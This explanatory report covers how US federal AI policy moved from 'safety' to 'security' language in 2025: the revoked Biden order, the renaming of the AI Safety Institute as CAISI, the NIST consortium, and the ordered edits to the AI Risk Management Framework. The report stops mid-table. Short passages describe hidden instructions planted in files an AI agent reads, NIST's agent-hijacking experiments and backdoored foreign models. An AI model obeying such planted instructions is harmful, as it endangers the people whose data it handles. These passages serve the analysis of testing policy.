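# How the United States government moved from AI safety to AI security in 2025

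## Federal language for AI risk before 2025 and the orders of January 2025

In 2025 the United States federal government changed the words it uses for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The Commerce Department took "safety" out of the name of its AI testing institute. The White House told the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guidance on AI risk. Officials spoke more about national security, cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems from China. The change followed Donald Trump's return to the presidency on 20 January and replaced language that federal agencies had developed under President Joe Biden. Whether the government's work changed as much as its words is harder to establish, and the answer differs by risk.

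### Who writes the documents and whom they bind

Much of the older vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, so companies follow its guidance because they find it useful or because a customer or another agency asks them to. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and open to organizations of any size in any sector.

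An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments of the executive branch. It binds them, within the limits of the laws Congress has passed, until a president withdraws it, which a new president can do with a signature. Private companies normally have no duties under an executive order unless the president uses a power over them that Congress has already granted.

### Safety and security

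Suppose a hospital lets an AI model manage its patient records, and the model deletes them. The patients lose the same records whether the model misread a routine request to clear out duplicates, with nobody intending harm, or followed an instruction that an intruder had hidden in a file it read.

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system whatever its cause, including error, accident and unintended behavior. AI security means preventing harm that an adversary does with, through or to an AI system. The misread request is therefore only a safety problem, while the intruder's attack is both a safety and a security problem. Some remedies, such as backup copies, help in both cases, but the tests differ. The hospital has to watch the model do ordinary work many times to find the error, while someone has to attack the model to find the weakness. An agency with a mandate only for security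 would have good reason to run the attack but little reason to count the ordinary mistakes.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI RMF, makes much the same distinction. It defines "safe" by outcome, regardless of cause: under defined conditions, a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. It defines "secure" by protection against unauthorized access and use, and its examples of security concerns include data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from) and model theft. This definition mainly concerns attacks on AI systems, while the security language of 2025 also covers people who use a working AI system to attack someone else.

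### The risk framework of 2023

NIST wrote the AI RMF over 18 months with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning it does its job accurately and consistently; safe; secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and recovers from shocks; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how and why it reached a result; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias kept in check.

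NIST treated validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, because a system that does not do its job should not be trusted. It expected the characteristics to conflict. Protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, for example, and a more accurate model can be harder to interpret. NIST left these tradeoffs to the organization using the system, though it called a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. It gave security no general precedence over fairness or transparency. It said that safety risks that could cause serious injury or death needed the most urgent treatment.

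The framework's method has four "functions": govern, map, measure and manage. The method is the same whether the danger comes from an error or an attacker. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and it applies at every stage. Mapping means working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there. Measuring means testing for those risks, and managing means deciding which to treat first and then treating them. The hospital in the example would name a person responsible for the model, list the files it can reach, count how many it wrongly deletes in trials, and then narrow its permissions.

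### Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" became the standard federal phrase for what AI ought to be. The order's list of definitions has 33 entries, including "crime forecasting" and "watermarking", but none for "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". The phrase covered a wide range of concerns. In the opening paragraph, Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weakened competition and risks to national security.

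Under the eight principles that followed, AI should be safe and secure, and policy should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy and civil liberties. The government should also manage its own use of AI well, and the United States should lead abroad, including on shared safeguards.

Biden's order already gave security a large place. Under the heading of safe and secure AI, it singled out risks involving biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, along with other national security dangers. Biden told the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber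 activity. The officials who put national security at the center in 2025 were elevating a subject that the older documents had covered alongside civil rights, labor and consumer protection.

Most of the order assigned tasks to agencies. Its most direct demand on AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Biden used the act to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", the order's category for general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, public health or safety. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. The order's definition of red-teaming covered discriminatory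 outputs and unforeseen behavior as well as misuse, so it included both safety and security concerns.

The order also began a process that could have made some voluntary guidance mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Biden instructed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI RMF into guidelines for these operators, and told agencies to then take steps toward making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory.

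The order gave NIST several tasks, including writing guidelines for red-teaming and a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. To continue this work, NIST founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, along with a consortium of outside organizations. Because the institute was NIST's creation, it could outlast the order that prompted it, and it did, though the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025.

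### The twelve risks of generative AI

The companion guidance appeared in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1. In it, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) profile for generative AI, the agency defined twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
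2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime.
4. Data privacy: leaks and unauthorized use of personal information.
5. Environmental impacts: damage from the heavy computing that models need.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform.
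7. Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
8. Information integrity: content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, or that feeds disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: easier hacking with AI's help, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: unlicensed copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
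11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content: including synthetic images of child sexual abuse and intimate images of adults without their consent.
12. Value chain and component integration: outside data or software whose origin and quality nobody can trace.

NIST suggested that organizations could sort the list into malfunctions, misuse by people and effects on society. Confabulation falls under malfunctions, while weapons information and hacking fall under misuse. Yet of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, NIST linked the weapons risk to "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", but not to "secure and resilient". In the federal language of 2024, then, a chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon was a safety problem. An official could later call the same danger a security problem without changing a single test, so a change of label does not necessarily mean a change of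 policy.

NIST listed only risks with some existing evidence behind them and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It was cautious even about weapons, citing research in which the language models of the time gave would-be biological attackers little more help than an ordinary search engine. The twelve risks on its list do not include a model escaping human control, although Biden had included evasion of human oversight in his definition of dual-use models nine months earlier.

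### The revocation and Order 14179

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. The AI order is the 59th item. Trump justified the whole list by saying that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" had corrupted institutions by displacing merit and hard work, that earlier border orders had endangered Americans, and that "climate extremism" had driven up inflation and regulation. None of these reasons is specific to AI, but the complaint about diversity was relevant to Order 14110 because Biden had based its civil rights principle partly on an earlier racial equity order, which Trump revoked in the same list.

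Trump gave his reasons specific to AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that to keep its lead the country must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that certain existing policies were barriers to innovation. He set a new aim for federal policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Axios (2025) reported that at the signing David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the policy was to make America the world capital of AI and "to dominate".

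Order 14179 takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Order 14110. It uses the word "safe" only once, in the title of the revoked order, and never uses the word "risk". It presents national security as a benefit of dominance and does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or foreign models. In January 2025, the administration replaced the language of risk with the language of competition. The shift to security came later in the year, with a list of security risks.

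The order required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify whatever conflicted with the new aim. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those items, as far as the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on agencies' own use of AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Under the order's text, measures that did not obstruct "dominance" could stay, although *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) described the order as telling officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. The AI RMF, which rests on an act of Congress, did not depend on Order 14110.

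The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organization, summarized the administration's case against Order 14110 as two complaints, that it burdened American companies enough to threaten the country's technological lead and that it reflected ideological bias and social agendas. The complaint about burden is hard to assess from the January orders, since Trump did not name a product that Order 14110 had delayed or a cost it had imposed. The reporting duty fell on a small group, the developers of very powerful models and the owners of very large computing clusters. But Biden's instruction on critical infrastructure pointed toward regulation, and a company could reasonably have expected more to follow. The complaint about ideology is a dispute over aims, since Biden regarded preventing discrimination by AI as part of making it trustworthy, while Trump regarded "engineered social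 agendas" as a defect to remove.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the administration's reasoning on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. World leaders had begun this series of meetings in Britain in 2023 to discuss AI safety, but by 2025 safety was taking up less and less of the agenda, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

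Vance said that American AI should remain the world's standard and the partner of choice for other countries, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship. Finally, he argued that AI policy should favor workers, and he expected the technology to make them more productive without replacing them.

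Vance objected to safety rules partly because they could favor large companies. When a dominant company asks for safety regulation, he argued, officials should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company, because large firms can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. He cited the European Union's privacy law, under which, he said, small firms face endless legal bills or the risk of massive fines. This argument is a reason to examine who is asking for a rule, but it does not show that the danger behind the rule is imaginary, and Vance did not dismiss any particular AI hazard. Biden, who supported safety rules, had also promised in Order 14110 to protect small developers from dominant firms.

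Vance distinguished between protecting a child from a predator online, which he said was legitimate, and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. This distinction later shaped federal guidance. As an example of ideological bias, he cited an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black.

Vance discussed security in terms of threats from foreign governments. He said that hostile states had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech, and that some had stolen AI to strengthen their militaries and spread propaganda. He promised to block such efforts, protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and cut off adversaries' access to dangerous capabilities. He also warned other countries against cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian states. The speech, given three weeks after the revocation of Order 14110,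 set safety aside in its opening minute but contained much of the later security agenda.

The government acted in line with Vance's speech. The United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement on AI at the summit, the Associated Press (2025) reported. However, near the end of the speech, Vance said that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", though he did not say which concerns he would keep.

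## The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Vance's delegation to Paris included no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that tests advanced models. The administration had cancelled trips by institute representatives and other Commerce and Homeland Security officials, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office went. Less than three months earlier, the United States had hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

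The absence had more than one possible explanation. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explained that the summit was devoted to the adoption of AI, so a team of safety testers had less to do there. The institute's staff also had reason to worry about their jobs. NIST was preparing to lay off 497 employees, according to reports cited in Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In February, Fortune (2025) considered whether the administration would gut the institute, and observed that this would not fit the stated views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their work on AI. He kept the office, but in June he renamed it and changed its tasks.

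### The research agreement of March 2025

The first reported change in wording involved the institute's consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement to contribute expertise, data, software or facilities to joint projects.

In early March 2025, NIST sent the members an updated agreement. Under the agreement, partner scientists were to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, Biometric Update reported. The previous version had encouraged members to find and correct discriminatory behavior in AI models, such as discrimination by gender, race, age or economic position.

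Biometric Update did not reproduce the agreement, but NIST's public documents are consistent with its report. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the NIST notice that founded the group, listed 17 fields in which members could offer expertise. The application page, which NIST updated in October 2026, lists 11. NIST removed all three of the reported terms, along with "trustworthy AI", "AI red teaming", "human-AI teaming and interaction" and "socio-technical methodologies". It added one field, "security vulnerabilities", and kept others such as governance, explainability and economic analysis.

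The newer page dates from December 2025, so the two lists do not establish that NIST made these cuts in March. But NIST did more than replace safety terms with security terms. It also removed red-teaming, a standard way of finding security flaws, from the list.

The practical effect is harder to judge. A university that wants to measure whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people could still offer that work under "test, evaluation, validation, and verification", a field on both lists, but it would have less reason to expect NIST to be interested. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) wrote that the order against "ideological bias" was beginning to reach government scientists and their partners, and asked how Republican priorities might affect the way NIST studies AI systems.

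### From the draft name to Lutnick's statement

As of 29 May 2025, the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name by calling it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to two sources in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the office kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work.

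Five days later, on 3 June, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), contains the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick did not explain why the department had dropped the draft name. The center would stay inside NIST and become industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems and for related research.

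Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that the center would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". In an opinion article the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick seemed to both reject and uphold national security standards.

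The two promises can be reconciled by reading the first as a complaint about binding rules and the second as a commitment to voluntary tests. But that complaint would fit the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 better than it fits the institute, which had tested companies' models by agreement with them.

### The six tasks and the older mission

Lutnick gave the center six tasks. Several documents describe the institute's original mission. The broadest is the founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). A day later, NIST (2023) added that the institute would evaluate AI with other federal agencies and align its testing with that of allied countries. In May 2024, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, released a strategy to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices,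 and support the institutions working on it. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarizes the strategy's two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

| Lutnick's list, June 2025 | Closest earlier task, 2023–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Support standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | Reworded, without "safety" |
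| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" | Test new models under agreements with their developers | Continued, with a new focus |
| Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Evaluate the most advanced AI models | New, apart from the testing of American models |
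| Look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems | No counterpart | New |
| Develop tests and carry them out with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Evaluate AI with other federal agencies | Continued |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and secure US dominance of international AI standards | Align tests and guidance with allied institutes | Reworded, with a different aim |
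| No counterpart | Develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Gone |
| No counterpart | Spread the practices of AI safety, working with civil society among others | Gone |

The clearest continuity between the institute and the center is the testing of companies' models. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The second task Lutnick gave the center continues this arrangement and extends it to outside evaluators.

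The renamed center also kept the institute's taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the institute had set up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute was therefore doing a good deal of security work while "safety" was still in its name. Lutnick's examples of risks are narrower than the taskforce's list. He named the Energy Department as a partner but did not mention nuclear or radiological dangers.

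The two new tasks concern foreign AI. Under Biden, the taskforce's stated purpose included preventing adversaries from misusing American technology. Lutnick added the danger to Americans of using an adversary's technology, such as a foreign model with a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes the model misbehave when someone supplies the right trigger. The center later published evaluations of Chinese models as part of this work.

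The sixth task changes the purpose of the office's work abroad. The institute was supposed to help allied governments test AI in compatible ways. Lutnick wanted the center to defend American companies from those governments' regulations when he considered them excessive. A common test can serve both purposes, because a company that passes it may not have to take a different test in each country. But an official following Lutnick's instructions would have reason to resist a strict common standard.

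The most prominent work dropped from the list was the authentication of AI-generated content. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had spoken in March 2024 about watermarking, which marks synthetic content so that people can tell it from real content. NIST continued to work on the subject outside the center. Its Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of the agency, was still evaluating tools for detecting deepfakes in March 2026, according to a briefing by NIST (2026).

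The small edit to the first task affects which failures the center is supposed to study. In the hospital example, guidelines on the "security of AI systems" would cover the intruder's attack but might not cover the misread request. The phrase "safety, security, and testing" in the founding announcement covered both.

### What makes a risk "demonstrable"

In the second task, the Commerce Department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not define "demonstrable risks", and the examples are of limited help because each is a broad subject that can include both well-tested claims and guesswork. In cybersecurity, for example, testers can check in an afternoon whether a model can find a flaw in a particular program, but nobody knows how to check a prediction that AI will one day disable every bank at once.

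"Demonstrable" could mean that the harm has already happened, that testers have found the dangerous ability or fault in an existing model, or, most broadly, that someone could design a test that would reveal the danger if it were real. The department is very unlikely to have meant the first, since it named biosecurity, a danger for which NIST had found only weak evidence in 2024. It also wrote of capabilities that "may pose risks", which suggests that it expected the center to test for dangers before they caused harm.

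Ordinary measurement practice suggests that the evidence for a demonstrable risk would have to include three things. The first is a result from testing an actual model, which other testers must be able to reproduce. The second is a comparison with what people can do without the model, because a model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to the danger of the textbook. The third is a plausible route from the result to the harm, since a model can pass a chemistry exam without being much use to someone in a laboratory. In March 2026, NIST described the center's draft guidelines for evaluators, which were meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, but it did not say how much evidence makes a risk demonstrable.

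Help with a known chemical synthesis meets these conditions fairly easily. To test whether a model can guide someone through a documented route to a toxic substance, testers can ask it about the steps and have chemists check its answers against the route. They can then give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, and have both groups attempt a harmless reaction of similar difficulty. If the volunteers with the model succeed more often, the difference measures "uplift", or how much the model adds to what a person could already do. Another laboratory can repeat the trial, and the same laboratory can run it again on the next model.

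The trial would leave some uncertainty, because an attacker would also have to obtain ingredients and avoid being caught. It might also show very little uplift, which would still be useful because officials would know they could spend their time on something else. It matters that the synthesis is known, because if the model proposed a new toxic substance, the chemists would have no correct answer to mark against and might have to make the substance to test the proposal.

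A failure that no deployed model has yet shown is harder to demonstrate. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, might help run an electricity network and gradually reduce its spare capacity over a year because it has learned that this cuts costs. Nobody would have attacked the agent or wanted this result. If the department requires a failure in real use, the risk will not be demonstrable until the network runs short of power.

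If the department accepts simulations, testers could build a copy of the network in software, run the agent through many simulated years and count how often the spare capacity falls below a safe level. Repeated failures would demonstrate the risk, but finding none would be less informative because the real network will differ from the copy and the next model may behave differently. No test of a current model can reveal a failure that depends on an ability only future models will have.

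The office already accepts simulated evidence of attacks. By January 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, its staff had published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. NIST reported that they built a replica of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. This let them demonstrate attacks without waiting for a real company to lose data. Researchers should likewise be able to demonstrate an accident in a simulated electricity network. The center's permission to study it would then depend on whether officials regard a blackout without an attacker as a matter of national security.

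The second condition, that a risk must be to national security, excludes more than the word "demonstrable" does. Discrimination by a hiring model is among the easiest AI risks to demonstrate. A tester can send the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race and count the rejections. Discrimination still falls outside the second task because the department asked only for risks to national security.

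A measurement agency has good reasons to ask that risks be demonstrable. Its staff is limited, and companies that lend it their models voluntarily are more likely to accept a finding they can reproduce. Requiring evidence also makes it harder for officials to justify a restriction by describing a frightening possibility, a practice that was part of Lutnick's complaint about national security. The preference for evidence predated 2025. NIST had kept speculative risks off its 2024 list, and Raimondo's strategy had described the lack of standard metrics and immature testing methods as obstacles to AI safety.

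The main argument against the standard is that some risks can be demonstrated only when it is too late to prevent them. Waiting for evidence does little harm when the problem is small and reversible, such as a chatbot giving a wrong opening time, but it could do great harm if the first clear evidence is a disaster. The standard is also circular, because someone has to fund the research that turns a vague worry into a test, and an agency that funds work only on demonstrable risks will not develop tests for the others.

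Tests can also understate risk. NIST warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt their methods. If testers fail to demonstrate a risk, they may simply not have tried hard enough. These objections are stronger if a risk must be demonstrable before the center can study it than if it must be demonstrable before the center can announce a result. The department's wording allows the second, milder reading, because it told the center to "focus" on demonstrable risks and did not forbid it to study others.

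### Continuity or narrowing

People who followed the office disagreed about how much had changed. The Commerce Department's press office did not immediately answer when CIO Dive asked how the new center differed from the old institute.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, as quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing. Both called for Congress to give the center enough resources. That gave them a reason to stress the parts of its work that both parties like, but the company agreements and the taskforce support their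 view that the center's work continued.

Others saw a change of purpose. Carvao thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but shifted the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A contributor to Tech Policy Press argued that the center seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration with other countries, and that treating AI as a national security issue would affect what researchers studied. The contributor conceded that the old institute had also served American dominance.

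Carson and the critics were partly describing different things. Carson was describing the staff's work testing models with companies and other agencies, which did continue, while the critics were describing the purpose of that testing. Later evidence favors the critics on the purpose. In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad to favor American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Three of the five are about adoption or competition, and none mentions accidents or unintended behavior.

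NIST as a whole narrowed its work less than the center did. Its Information Technology Laboratory still ran a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which helps organizations evaluate the positive and negative effects of the systems they use. A hospital that wanted to know how often its model made ordinary mistakes could still get help from NIST, though none of the center's six tasks covered that work.

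### The consortium's new name

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost a year longer than the institute. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, following a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST said the group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI systems.

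In 2026, NIST reused its 2023 sentence about the consortium's purpose, but changed the goal of the techniques and metrics from "to promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" to "to promote the development and use of AI". The rest of the sentence, about a "new measurement science" that would be "proven, scalable, and interoperable", is almost the same.

The work changed less than this sentence suggests. NIST announced six task groups:

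- preparing early drafts of standards for testing AI systems;
- developing tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts;
- finding gaps in the science of evaluation;
- studying the limitations of generative AI together with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community;
- writing templates for documenting models and data;
- sharing methods for evaluating chemical and biological security, a group that NIST restarted from the old consortium.

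The group working with IARPA has "bias effects" in its title and covers misinformation, a word the administration wanted removed from NIST's main risk framework at the time. NIST said the group's purpose was the "confident, effective use of large language models for intelligence analysis". A model that invents facts causes much the same problem for an intelligence analyst as for a member of the public, and research on the fault could help both, but the stated beneficiary is now the analyst.

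The consortium's output before and after the change is difficult to compare. NIST promised in 2023 that the group's work would be "open and transparent", but the agency published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, even as membership grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In July 2026, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had largely stopped.

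The amended agreement makes outsiders less likely to learn more from the members. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives the exact text that members may use to describe their participation publicly and warns that the agency will act against statements that go further. Members may repost NIST's announcements but must send opinion articles to the agency for clearance. The approved text says that the consortium promotes "innovative and secure development and use of AI", whereas the corresponding words in 2023 were "safe and trustworthy".

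### Britain and the international network

The British government had changed the name of its own AI Safety Institute almost four months before Lutnick's announcement. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

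Kyle and Lutnick chose similar examples of serious risks, but Kyle took a different view of uncertain ones. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a statement to the UK Parliament ten days later, he cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. "We do not yet know the full extent of these risks," he said, but he added that Britain must not ignore them. This gave the institute a reason to study failures that nobody had yet demonstrated. Kyle also named other government programs that would deal with bias, while Lutnick did not assign the subject to anyone.

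Britain kept much of its AI safety work after renaming its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's first grant fund under the new name offered up to £200,000 per project for research on topics including human oversight and control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute now describes its mission as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and does not limit these to risks from adversaries.

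The international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, but did not add "security". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in November 2024 with the aim of starting a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the members later met in Seoul to continue work on common evaluation practices.

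When the network changed its name, the United States was still one of its ten members, although Lutnick had not mentioned allied institutes in his six tasks. In March 2026, NIST also listed the British institute among the center's partners. The center had kept up the collaboration that the critic in Tech Policy Press feared it would abandon, but its work with allies was now called measurement.

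## The instruction to remove misinformation, diversity and climate from the AI Risk Management Framework

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to have NIST revise the AI Risk Management Framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The copy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists this among many "recommended policy actions", but NIST treats it as an assignment. The White House named subjects to delete without offering substitutes, whereas the Commerce Department replaced old words with new ones when it renamed the AI Safety Institute.

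### The instruction's place in the plan

The White House put the instruction in a section of the plan called "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", while cybersecurity and biosecurity appear in other parts. It argued that because AI will profoundly affect how Americans educate their children, do their jobs and consume media, developers should build it with freedom of expression in mind and government policy should not interfere. It also said the AI the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". In the same section, it called for ideological neutrality in federal purchases of language models and for tests of Chinese models for censorship.

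Fortune (2025) linked the plan to a long-standing complaint among Trump's supporters in the technology industry that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have a liberal bias.

The White House's stated reasons fit some of the three subjects better than others. Misinformation involves speech, and a government that asks companies to control it may end up influencing what people can read, as Vance worried in Paris. Diversity policies could count as a "social engineering agenda". But the White House gave no reason in that section for removing climate change, although Trump had complained of "climate extremism" when he revoked Biden's orders in January. It made the deletion and the turn to security part of the same plan, but it justified the deletion on grounds of free speech and did not argue there that any of the three subjects was distracting NIST from security.

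The administration also had a reason to keep the framework. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House blamed the slow adoption of AI in fields such as healthcare partly on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The AI RMF is a federal attempt to provide that kind of guidance.

### What AI RMF 1.0 contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the White House wanted revised, does not name two of the three subjects, as the words "misinformation", "disinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in it. CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, noted in its summary of the plan that the framework does not mention misinformation or disinformation.

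The framework does mention diversity, equity and inclusion twice, in a longer phrase that adds "accessibility". NIST divided the framework's four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories of outcomes for organizations to achieve. Under the category GOVERN 3, organizations should give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. An appendix lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among the people who help design AI systems, along with data scientists, product managers and others.

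NIST has two short passages to edit if it takes the instruction literally, and many more if it also applies the instruction to ideas related to the named terms.

| Passage in AI RMF 1.0 | What it covers | Literal reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3 | Priority for workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | Remove | Remove |
| Appendix on people who work on AI | Diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility experts as participants in design | Remove | Remove |
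| GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 | Teams that vary in demographics, disciplines and experience | Keep | Remove, or limit to expertise |
| Fairness section and MEASURE 2.11 | Harmful bias and tests for it | Keep | Remove "equity", or the whole subject |
| MEASURE 2.12 | Environmental impact of training and managing models | Keep | Remove |
| Eight mentions of "planet" | The planet among the things AI can help or harm | Keep | Remove |

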